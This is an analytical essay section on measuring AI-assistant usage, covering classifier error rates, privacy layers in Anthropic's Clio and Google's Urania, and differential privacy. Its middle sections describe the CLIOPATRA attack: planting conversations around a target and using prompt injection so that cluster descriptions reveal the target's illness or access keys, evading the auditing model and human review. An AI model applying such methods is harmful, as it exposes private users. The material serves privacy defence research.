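Analysts can reduce some of these errors by rewording their questions, but they need to check whether the new wording works. In a pilot with three outside research groups, Anthropic (2026) had the groups test their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withheld the results of one question from the Oxford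 group because staff strongly suspected that poor wording had distorted the clusters. Nobody in the study could read the chats to confirm this, and a less obvious error could easily have gone unnoticed.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measures how often such choices lead researchers to a wrong statistical conclusion. Without correction, they did so in 31% to 50% of cases. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for identifying ideology or the framing of an issue with some models and prompts. Wrong conclusions occurred even with accurate labeling and careful prompting. Newer models may do better, but because the risk varies between tasks, Clio's results on topics may not carry over to questions that need more interpretation.

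Models from 2026 still give considerably different results. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing company Pinterest runs every day. On one policy, Claude Opus 4.6 caught a share of violations 14 percentage points lower than a trained human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's share was 4 points higher than the reviewer's. A majority vote of three model calls caught a share 5 points lower than the reviewer's but raised fewer false alarms.

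The problem can be much worse in long conversations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge that checked conversations between customers and automated agents handling transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and it flagged nothing in one set of conversations that did contain defects.

Sharma and colleagues validated their classifiers for disempowerment potential, the chance that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. One person rated 50 conversations on seven questions, using a four-level scale from none to severe. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

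A cheaper model had first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers would have rated moderate or severe on at least one question. The classifier for treating the assistant as an authority also wrongly flagged some conversations in which users had made the assistant call *them* "Master." Sharma and colleagues caution that their method doesn't provide high-precision estimates.

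### When the pattern is rare

In one study, the most common severe problem was that a conversation was likely to distort the user's beliefs about reality. This occurred in 0.076% of conversations. If that is the true rate, 760 of every million conversations show the pattern. A classifier that catches all 760 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,240 adds 999 false flags. About 57% of its flags are then false, and the measured rate is 0.176%, more than twice the true rate.

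This classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 conversations that don't show the pattern. For nine in ten of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 12,000. When the pattern is rare, missed cases distort the measured rate less than false flags do. Missing half of the true cases would halve their contribution to the measured rate, but false flags can outnumber true ones many times over.

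At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that falsely flagged posts were usually borderline rather than harmless. If the same is true of conversations, many of those falsely flagged as "severe" are really mild or moderate cases. The count would then overstate severe cases but still reflect a real problem.

The published figure corresponds to about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations that passed the first screen. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly rated only 0.5% of those 110,233 as severe, around 550 of the 1,140 would be false positives. Fifty hand-rated conversations can't rule this out, because even if the model rated all 50 correctly, its error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

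### Correcting for the errors

If analysts know how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can in principle work back to the true rate. Sensitivity, s, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Specificity, c, is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is θ, the share of conversations flagged is

p = s × θ + (1 − c) × (1 − θ)

The two terms are the true flags and the false ones. Solving for the true rate gives

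θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation for language models. The formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds on the estimator and adds confidence intervals.

A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 0.168% of conversations when the true rate is 0.076%, and the formula turns 0.168% back into 0.076%. But in practice analysts have to estimate the specificity by checking conversations by hand. If they check 2,000 conversations that don't show the pattern, they should find two false flags on average, but they could easily find none or four. The table assumes that they know everything else exactly.

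| False flags among 2,000 checked | Corrected rate | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.187% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.132% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.076% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.020% | 18% |
| 4 or more | Below zero | 14% |

One extra false flag in the check lowers the corrected rate from 0.076% to 0.020%. The correction subtracts one small number from another of similar size, so a tiny error in either changes the result a lot. To bring the corrected rate within 0.02 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time, analysts would need to check about 120,000 conversations by hand, which would defeat the purpose of a system designed so that people don't read them.

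Negative rates occur in real studies. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a dataset with only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a specificity of 96.8% for a model that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs. If a model with that specificity looked for a pattern present in 0.076% of conversations, it would produce about 42 false flags for every true case.

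A weak classifier is a separate problem because the denominator, s + c − 1, is then small and magnifies every error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls the denominator J and notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J². *Catching One in Five* illustrates this with a judge whose sensitivity is about 20%. If that judge flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on its exact sensitivity and specificity.

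At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate. They monitor the classifier's errors and apply the correction only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example above, false flags make up well over half of the measured rate, so Pinterest's rule would call for the correction, but the correction is unreliable with so many false flags.

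### Detecting a rise

A developer may care less about the exact rate than about whether it is increasing. Suppose the true rate rises from 0.076% to 0.10%, an increase of nearly a third. The standard formula for the number of conversations needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, known as 80% power. The answer is about 240,000 conversations per period, or 480,000 for one comparison. The analyst would expect about 182 cases in the first period and 240 in the second. Each outside group in Anthropic's pilot received results from roughly 250,000 conversations, enough for one of the two periods.

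This assumes a perfect classifier. With 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity in both periods, the measured rate would rise from 0.168% to 0.190%. A true increase of 32% would look like an increase of 13%, and detecting it would take about 600,000 conversations per period. A constant error makes a trend harder to see but doesn't create a false one, so the analyst can tell the direction of the change without knowing the exact size of the error.

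The measured rate would rise by the same amount if the true rate stayed at 0.076% but the share of other conversations wrongly flagged rose from 0.100% to 0.122%, which is 22 more false flags per 100,000 conversations. Collecting more data wouldn't help, since a larger sample would only make the analyst more confident that the true rate had risen.

Several ordinary events could cause such a change. A developer might release an assistant that sounds warmer, and the classifier might mislabel some of that warmth as validation of false beliefs. Users might take up a new kind of role-play in which characters call each other "Master." Or the developer might replace the classifier, and the differences between models at Pinterest suggest that this could matter a great deal.

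Fiedler shows that a comparison can go badly wrong when a classifier's errors depend on whose text it reads. In one test, a language model graded answers to biology questions from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind because the grader judged its answers less reliably. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared estimate of the grader's errors made the result worse, putting Gemma 3 behind by 33 points. A developer who used a classifier's error rates on last year's assistant to correct this year's figures could run into the same problem.

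Better sampling can reduce the amount of data needed. Pinterest samples posts that a lightweight model scores as risky more often than others, then gives each one less weight in the estimate to compensate. This raised the share of violations in its samples six- to elevenfold. Every post can still be selected, whereas a screen like the one Sharma and colleagues used removes some conversations, so the final rate can't include any cases the screen misses.

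However, sampling can't correct for changes in a classifier's error rate. When a measured rate jumps at Pinterest, staff rerun the classifier on the same posts and send the most influential ones to human experts before accepting the rise as real. An AI developer can do the same only with conversations it has kept. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so for their historical analysis Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated. Rerunning the classifier also can't show whether a new assistant or new habits among users have changed its error rate. That requires people to label fresh conversations from each period by hand. These could come from users who have agreed to let researchers read them, but those users may talk to the assistant differently from other users.

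## Layered privacy protections and the attempts to break them

Keeping analysts away from conversations protects users only if the published results don't reveal private details from those conversations. A cluster description that mentioned a man in Duluth, his sister Ruth and their late father's house would identify Tom to anyone who knows the family. Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that extensive testing has confirmed that research results contain no identifiable private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, to include anything that points to a small group or a specific organization, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees.

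### Four layers

Clio has four protections between the raw conversation and the published cluster. First, the model that summarizes each conversation is instructed to leave out private details, so it removed Ruth and Duluth from Tom's conversation before grouping.

The minimum cluster size protects people whose requests are so unusual that a description without names would still identify them. The minimum applies to accounts as well as conversations because one person can fill a cluster. Without the account rule, Tom's eighty requests for help with Ruth might have appeared as their own cluster.

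The model that names and describes each cluster also has instructions to omit private details. Because it describes what many summaries share, a detail found in only one of them should usually disappear. Finally, an auditing model reads each name and description, without seeing the conversations, and removes any cluster whose text contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues don't rely on any single layer. If each of the three language models missed one leak in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one leak in 1,000 would get past all three. But all three are versions of Claude with similar instructions, so they may well miss the same harmless-looking details. Tamkin and colleagues list such correlated failures among the remaining risks.

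### Scoring 5,000 conversations

The auditing model scores text from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or higher counts as acceptable.

| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a very small group | A request to improve a résumé, with the résumé included |
| 2 | A specific organization or community | A jingle for a named startup |
| 3 | A few thousand people | An email inviting family to Springfield, Ohio |
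| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of added context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | Nobody | An analogy for two data types in Python |

Tamkin and colleagues used this scale on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the summarizing step, the share fell to about 1.5%. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

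They also tested the auditing model on 1,237 cluster descriptions, after inserting fictional private information, such as names, addresses and financial details, into about half of them. The model classified 98% of the descriptions correctly.

The test found no privacy failures in the cluster descriptions, but 5,000 conversations would yield only about 50 descriptions if each cluster held 100 conversations, as the team assumed in its cost estimate. That sample is too small to rule out a failure rate of about 6%.

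The auditing model also produced the measurements, so they would miss any private information it can't detect. Its scores depend on whether a text identifies someone, not on how sensitive the text is. In one example from its instructions, a conversation about severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 because nothing in it points to a particular person. That is reasonable as long as readers have no other way to work out whose conversations are in the cluster.

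### What a minimum size can guarantee

The minimum cluster size resembles k-anonymity, an older rule for releasing tables of personal data. Suppose a hospital wants to publish each patient's age, sex, postcode and diagnosis. Under k-anonymity with k set to 5, every combination of age, sex and postcode in the table must belong to at least five patients. The hospital can achieve this by making entries vaguer, for example by replacing "47" with "40 to 49." A neighbor who knows all three facts about a patient then finds at least five matching rows and can't tell which is the patient's. A well-known weakness is that the neighbor still learns the diagnosis if all the matching rows list the same one.

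Clio has no equivalent guarantee. The hospital's rule covers every column that could identify a patient, while the conversations in a cluster are only similar to one another. Clio also publishes a free-text description of each cluster, which could still mention Duluth even if the cluster held 1,000 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say these rich descriptions make it difficult to apply k-anonymity or differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a system releases.

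*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how easily cluster summaries can expose a detail from a single conversation. Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics and planted unique strings, including invented email addresses, phone numbers and short phrases, in about 60% of them. He then clustered the conversations and searched the published summaries for exact copies of the strings.

Mehta considered summarizing a cluster by listing its most distinctive keywords or by quoting example conversations. Quoting exposed at least one planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. But each summary quoted very few conversations, so quoting exposed only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings, or about 3%, and the risk to any one person was small. Mehta gives no leak rate for the keyword summaries, which he uses to illustrate a method that doesn't copy users' sentences.

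Leakage fell to zero when Mehta required at least 25 conversations per cluster and had software remove text that looked like an email address, phone number or planted string. These measures also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. He didn't test them separately, but his counts suggest that the removal software accounted for nearly all of the reduction in leakage. All 32 remaining clusters contained planted strings, and only two clusters with planted strings had not leaked in the first run. If the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 would still have leaked with the size rule alone.

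The software also had the planted strings' format, an advantage it wouldn't have with real secrets. Mehta didn't test Clio, whose models write new sentences instead of quoting users. His results show that a minimum size offers little protection when the text itself contains a personal detail.

Even true k-anonymity fails against someone who can add records. If the neighbor adds four invented patients to the hospital's table, all with the real patient's age, sex and postcode, the fifth matching row belongs to the real patient. In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Ted points out that researchers have known about this kind of attack for decades, and that the original analysis of Clio overlooked it. Anyone with a Claude account can add conversations to the data that Clio samples.

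### Planting conversations around a target

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built an attack on this principle. They ran it on a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations and reported the weakness to Anthropic. Kairouz also worked on Urania, Google's alternative to Clio.

Suppose an attacker knows a woman's age and one of her symptoms, suspects that she has asked an assistant about her health, and wants to know her diagnosis. The attacker adds conversations that Clio is likely to group with hers, one fewer than the minimum cluster size. If her conversation joins them, the cluster reaches the minimum and Clio publishes a description; otherwise, Clio discards the cluster. The attacker can therefore infer from a published description that her conversation is in the cluster. The attacker also uses prompt injection, planting text that a model mistakes for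 instructions, to make the description more likely to include her illness.

In the main test, Annamalai and colleagues mixed each of 100 target conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible illnesses. The attacker also knew which models the system used and its minimum cluster size. The team tried four families of models and let the attacker give no answer when no description matched the target.

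| Models in the local copy | Targets for whom the attacker named an illness | Correct answers among these |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen. Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, so the 17% measured with Claude is more relevant to Clio, although the copy used a newer model to write descriptions than Anthropic did in 2024. All 17 of the attacker's answers in that test were correct, but so small a sample is compatible with a true precision as low as about 84%. When the attacker had to guess for every target, it succeeded 34% of the time with Claude, or 39% when a language model helped read the descriptions. A language model that knew only the target's age, gender and symptom guessed correctly 22% of the time.

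Much of the attack's success depended on which personal details remained after the first layer. Before planting anything, Annamalai and colleagues checked the summaries of the target conversations. Summaries by Claude Haiku 3 included the person's illness in 49% of cases, their gender in 53% and their age in 22%. Some of this disclosure is hard to avoid, because the illness is often the topic of the conversation and a summary without it would be of little use to a health researcher.

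They also tried the attack on 100 invented programming conversations that each contained a secret access key, and recovered 56 of the keys with Claude models. The target conversations asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made it more likely to appear in the summary. Still, an access key is clearly private, whereas an illness without a name attached may not be.

### Why the auditing model missed the leaks

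Annamalai and colleagues left the auditing model out of the main experiments and tested it separately. They gave it 163 cluster descriptions from which their attack had correctly extracted an illness when the attacker knew five symptoms. The auditing model flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top score of 5. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for all four model families made no difference.

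The model's explanations were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender were common demographic information, and that the symptoms were generic. This was largely correct by the standard in its instructions. A description of a 47-year-old with lung cancer fits many people, and it exposes one of them only because the attacker knows who among them used the assistant and that every other conversation in the cluster is fake. That knowledge isn't in the text, so an auditor that reads only the text can't take it into account. The 98% accuracy in Anthropic's own test is weak evidence about this problem, because the team had written the private details into the text of the descriptions.

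A human reviewer might notice something odd about such a cluster, so Annamalai and colleagues built a second version of the attack that disguised the descriptions. With Claude models, this version kept the target's age, gender and symptoms out of about 85% of the descriptions, and the attacker still named an illness for 25% of targets, compared with 26% without the disguise. The team counted personal details in the descriptions but didn't test whether people would find them suspicious.

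### Larger samples

The attack was much less effective on larger datasets. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker named an illness for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. In a larger dataset, the planted conversations are less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's. The outside studies in Anthropic's pilot were larger, at about 250,000 conversations each.

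Annamalai and colleagues argue that a system has a serious privacy failure if it clearly exposes even two people in a hundred. Privacy researchers usually apply this standard because they think a protection should hold for everyone, including people with unusual data. Someone deciding whether to ask Claude about a symptom might reasonably care more about how likely an attack is to succeed against them.

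Random sampling lowers that likelihood further. In the experiments, the target's conversation was always in the dataset. If a real study sampled one conversation in 100, the target's conversation would have a 1% chance of being included. With a 2% success rate after that, the attack would work about once in 5,000 attempts at best. The attacker would also need to plant about 100 times as many conversations to get enough of them into the sample. Frequent users are more exposed. If Tom had eighty similar conversations during the study period, there would be about a 55% chance that the sample included at least one.

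An attacker who doesn't know the sampling rate or the minimum size can plant extra conversations, but this makes the target's summary less likely to be sampled. With 1,000 planted conversations in the cluster, the target's summary has about a 5% chance of being among the 50 given to the describing model. Annamalai and colleagues tested this case with 100,000 conversations and found that the planted conversations landed in the same cluster as the target's 9% of the time with Claude models. Together, these figures give a success rate below half a percent.

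### The Imperial College audit

In August 2026, Anthropic published the clusters from its pilot with outside researchers. Before the release, it hired outside specialists to attack the data. Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab studies privacy mainly from an attacker's point of view, and has previously researched prompt injection and the limits of anonymization.

Anthropic gave the lab the clusters and a privacy threat model, a document that sets out what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. Anthropic staff had already checked every cluster by hand. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users or otherwise violate the threat model, and Anthropic offered more credits if needed.

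Anthropic based the threat model partly on the "motivated intruder" standard of the UK Information Commissioner's Office. It assumes a competent person who uses any publicly available resource to identify someone. Anthropic's version also has access to the most capable AI models and knows how the system works, including prompts much like the real ones. The threat model lists four harms:

- connecting a named person to their use of Claude, such as a conversation about their bankruptcy
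- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, even if the data never states it
- learning something about the members of a small group, such as one local congregation
- connecting an organization to activity it hasn't made public, such as a product plan

An attacker can succeed without narrowing a cluster down to one person. Anthropic says that narrowing it down to twenty possible people matters much more if the cluster is about ending a relationship than if it is about swimming.

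Clio may hide a category because it contains too few people, but readers can sometimes work out its size by subtraction. If a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration, the remaining conversation must be in the hidden "high" category. Anthropic treats a disclosure like this as a harm only if it leads to one of the four outcomes above.

The lab identified no users and found no violation of the threat model. It linked one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic didn't consider this a violation, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and run the lab's linking method on future releases.

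This is useful evidence about people who try to identify users from published data alone. It provides almost no evidence about planted conversations, because the lab received finished clusters and could not add anything to the sample. The threat model is an outsider who works only from what Anthropic publishes.

### Whether planting is practical

Anthropic considered whether an attacker could plant conversations and judged this possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. The attacker wouldn't know what question the researchers were asking, or when to plant the conversations, because Anthropic announces a study's dates only afterward. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a tight enough cluster, and get past the auditing model and human reviewers.

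Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outside researchers access weakens this argument, because a dishonest researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could learn the details of a study in advance and plant conversations to match. Anthropic's threat model covers malicious researchers, but separately from people who plant conversations. Its safeguards against malicious researchers are a close review of the study's design and a trial run on WildChat. Neither would necessarily catch someone who proposed an innocent question and planted conversations through other accounts. Anthropic could make this harder by randomly choosing which past dates a study covers and not telling the researchers the dates until the study is over.

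Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as evidence that bad actors already send Claude huge numbers of fake conversations. ThePrint reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic said the exchanges came from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts and were meant to help train a competing model.

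A large organization can therefore produce enough traffic, at least for a while. But Anthropic noticed these accounts, and copying a valuable model is worth much more than learning a neighbor's diagnosis. Some attackers may value information about one person more highly. The same Anthropic report describes people who used Claude to build systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

Ted takes a middle position. He suggests that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, because random sampling reduces the risk and Anthropic, as far as he knew, wasn't sharing the data publicly. But he criticizes Anthropic's 2024 privacy analysis for presenting the design as safe in itself, without relying on either condition. Anthropic has since released the pilot's clusters publicly and said it hopes to expand the program, so sampling and secrecy about dates now matter more.

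The planned increase in minimum cluster sizes should also help against planting. If the minimum rose to 500 accounts, an attacker would need to get nearly 500 accounts into the sample, and a model that reads 50 summaries to describe the cluster would have only a 10% chance of reading the target's.

Annamalai and colleagues have shown that a single attack can get past all four layers, which undermines the claim that the layers are safe by design. The Imperial audit supports the narrower claim that skilled attackers with only the published clusters couldn't identify anyone in two weeks. No published test has planted conversations in a live run with random sampling, secret dates and human review all in place. Anthropic could run such a test without risk to real users by creating accounts for fictional patients and asking an outside team to discover their illnesses.

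## Mathematical privacy guarantees and what they cost

Planted conversations can get past Clio's heuristic layers, whereas differential privacy limits what a report can reveal even if every model fails to detect a problem. Google's Urania applies differential privacy to conversations with an assistant, and Annamalai and colleagues cite Urania as an example of a system with formal guarantees.

### What epsilon and delta mean

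Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes Tom's conversation about the house. A differentially private system adds randomness to its calculations, so the same data can produce different reports. It has to satisfy this inequality for every such pair of datasets and every possible outcome:

P(outcome with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

The inequality must also hold with the two datasets swapped. An outcome can be any feature of the report, such as whether it contains a cluster on family property.

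Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7. Suppose a report has a 10% chance of containing the property cluster without Tom's conversation. Including his conversation can raise that chance to at most 27%, plus δ. A neighbor who was 50% sure that Tom's conversation was in the data could become at most 73% sure after reading the report. If ε is 5, the neighbor could become up to 99.3% sure.

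Delta (δ) is an allowance for outcomes that exceed the limit. It needs to be tiny, because a system that published one full conversation, chosen at random from a million, would satisfy the inequality with a δ of about one in a million.

The guarantee holds even if the neighbor wrote every other conversation in the dataset, because those conversations are in both versions of the data being compared. But readers can still learn general facts. If a report shows that most people who argue with siblings argue about property, the neighbor might guess that Tom does too, whether or not the data included him.

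### From conversations to keywords

As Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe, Urania first summarizes and embeds each conversation, much as Clio does.

In ordinary k-means clustering, removing Tom's conversation would move a center slightly. Urania uses a randomized version that limits how much any one conversation can affect the centers. This version outputs only the centers, and the system then privately assigns each conversation to the nearest one.

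Next, Urania counts the conversations in each cluster, adds random noise to the counts, and skips clusters whose noisy count is below a threshold. The noise sometimes lifts an empty cluster to the threshold. Urania gives that cluster random keywords, since leaving it out would reveal that it was empty.

A language model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and gives each conversation up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Tom's conversation might get "family," "property" and "writing." Urania counts how many conversations received each keyword, adds noise to every count, and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts.

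Finally, a language model writes the cluster's name and description from those keywords alone. Google Research points out that prompt injection can't make the model reveal private details, because it has no access to the conversations or their summaries. An attacker could still plant enough conversations to distort the keyword counts, because differential privacy doesn't ensure that the data are genuine.

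### Adding up the budget

The centers, cluster sizes and keyword counts each have a budget. Liu and colleagues proved that the budget for the whole system is their sum:

ε = ε(centers) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords)

To see why, suppose the first two budgets are both 1. Tom's conversation can make a given set of centers at most e times as likely, and then a given set of sizes at most e times as likely. The combination is therefore at most e × e = e² times as likely, which corresponds to a budget of 2. The keyword budget counts only once because Tom's conversation belongs to just one cluster, however many there are.

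Writing the descriptions adds nothing to the total privacy loss. The model works only from the noisy keywords, so a particular description can appear only if Urania selected keywords that lead to it, and the inequality already limits how much Tom's conversation can change the chance of selecting them. For the same reason, Google can arrange the finished descriptions into a hierarchy or a map without further privacy loss.

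Every step that uses the data has to count toward the privacy budget, even one that only chooses a setting. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Alice belongs either to one ordinary group or to that group and an embarrassing one. An attacker adds 82 people who belong to one group and 17 who belong to two. The system then sets a limit using the exact 83rd percentile of groups per person. That percentile is 2 if Alice is in the embarrassing group and 1 if she isn't, so an attacker who learns it can tell whether she is a member.

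### Which keywords survive the noise

One conversation can add 1 to as many as five keyword counts, for a total change of 5. With a keyword budget of 1, Urania hides this change by adding noise with a scale of 5 to every count:

P(noise = x) is proportional to e^(−|x|/5)

Changing one count by 1 alters the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(1/5). Changing five counts by 1 each alters it by a factor of at most e, as the budget requires. About 95% of the time, the noise is between −15 and 15.

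Suppose 150 of the sampled conversations in one large cluster receive the keyword "family" and three receive "probate." The noisy count for "family" will probably be between 135 and 165, which keeps it near the top. The noisy count for "probate" could easily be −4 or 11. About a quarter of the keywords that no conversation received will have noisy counts above 3, so "probate" will usually be hard to tell apart from them.

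The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. If the system sampled ten times as many conversations, the counts would be about 1,500 and 30, with the same amount of noise. Widespread patterns are therefore easy to detect despite the noise, and larger samples can reveal rarer ones.

The noise is even smaller for a yes-or-no question, since one conversation can change only one count. With a budget of 1, its standard deviation is about 1.4. In the earlier example of a rate rising from 0.076% to 0.10%, the number of cases rose from 182 to 240. Sampling error would typically move each figure by about 14 or 15, so adding differential privacy would have almost no effect on the chance of detecting the rise. Differential privacy limits the results much more when analysts want a system to find and describe patterns they haven't specified.

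### Urania compared with a simplified Clio

Clio's code isn't public, so Liu and colleagues wrote a simplified version without its privacy protections. They ran it and Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, treated the simplified Clio's topics as correct, and measured how many of them Urania also found. The privacy budgets below include 1 for creating the keyword list from the conversations.

| Total epsilon | Most that one conversation can multiply an outcome's chance | Topics matched |
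|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| 5 | 148 | 8% |

Urania found most of the topics only with a privacy budget so large that its formal guarantee means little. The guarantee is a worst-case limit, so the actual protection may be much better. At the strictest setting, which still allows a factor of 148, Urania missed more than 90% of the topics.

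The private clustering method caused much of the loss. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest, and some cluster centers were so poorly placed that no conversations belonged to them. When epsilon fell from 17 to 14, Urania lost 11% of its clusters but 36% of its matched topics. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method tends to drop certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't identify which in their tests. A better clustering method might reduce the loss.

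Other measures in the study did not reflect this problem. The average similarity between the two systems' descriptions was slightly higher at the strictest privacy setting than with no noise. When a language model compared the two systems' descriptions, it chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but when it scored them separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Those scores miss some losses in quality. For example, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication," while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology." Liu and colleagues think human judges might notice such losses more readily.

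The Urania paper also tested whether an attacker could detect a sensitive conversation in the data. The test used 100 synthetic conversations, one about a sensitive health topic. The systems ran 200 times, with that conversation included in half of the runs. The attacker looked for a published description that resembled it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio.

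This difference is too small to establish that Urania leaked less, although Google Research presents it as evidence of significantly stronger protection. With 200 runs, chance alone would typically move each score by about 0.04. Urania also had an epsilon of 21, which allows a factor of more than a billion, so its low score is probably due more to a weak attack than to a strong guarantee. The theorem is a much better reason to trust Urania, if epsilon is small.

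### Many conversations and many reports

Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, but Tom has had eighty about messages to Ruth. Removing all of them means applying the inequality eighty times, so a privacy budget of 1 per conversation becomes 80 for Tom, which is no practical limit.

In one respect, Urania protects Tom less than Clio does, because its size threshold doesn't depend on how many accounts the conversations came from. If all eighty of his requests mentioned Duluth, the word might even end up on a keyword list made from private conversations. Liu and colleagues leave open the problem of protecting all of a user's conversations together.

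Regular reports make this harder. If each weekly report uses only that week's conversations, each conversation appears in only one report and its budget doesn't grow. But Tom appears every week. Even if each report limited the effect of everything he did that week to an epsilon of 1, simple addition would give a total of 52 over a year. The same would happen to a single conversation if 52 reports reused it.

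If the yearly total had to stay at 1, each report could use only 1/52 of the budget. The noise in the keyword example would then have a scale of 260 instead of 5, and even a keyword found in 150 conversations would disappear. More exact formulas give lower totals, but they help mainly when the budget for each report is well below 1.

A developer could avoid the buildup by sampling different people each week. That works for studying homogenization but not cumulative influence. To measure that, a system could instead analyze a year of each person's conversations and return one yes-or-no answer, such as whether the person had started asking for more help with the same task. Each person would then affect only one count, so the noise would be small. But the system would have to link each person's conversations before adding noise, and analysts would have to wait a year for the result.

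OpenAI uses differential privacy for its recurring Signals data. For version 1.0, it classified 100,000 ChatGPT messages a month and published shares by topic, age group and other categories, with an epsilon of 2 per message. One message could affect up to 21 of the 24 breakdowns, with a weight of up to 1.5 in each. OpenAI used a type of noise that scales with the square root of the sum of the squared weights, √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.9, so publishing 21 breakdowns required only about 4.6 times as much noise as publishing one.

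OpenAI's formula gives a standard deviation of roughly 20 messages, before a further reduction for the random sampling. That hardly affects a topic with 10,000 messages, but it matters more for a rare topic in a small US state.

The guarantee doesn't cover a person who sends many messages, although sampling protects such people considerably. Chatterji and colleagues' earlier figures imply about 2.65 billion messages a day in June 2025. If someone sent 1,000 messages that month, there was roughly a one-in-800 chance that any were sampled. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) shows that OpenAI had reached version 3.0 by October 2026. If a new version recalculates old months from the same messages with fresh noise, the privacy budgets for those messages add up.

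### Patterns missing from the list

A larger sample can overcome noise but not a missing keyword. Suppose 10,000 people ask for help with retirement speeches and most of the replies use a river metaphor. If the keyword list includes "speech writing" but no word for rivers or metaphors, Urania would report only that many people wanted help with speeches. Liu and colleagues explain the misplaced conversation about Russian in a similar way.

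Urania's hybrid method starts with a keyword list made from the public WildChat data. A language model then reads private conversations and suggests additional keywords where necessary. Because a rare word could identify someone, each suggestion joins the list only if its noisy count passes a threshold. With five suggestions per conversation, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, the threshold is 66 conversations, so a word suggested in only three would almost never pass.

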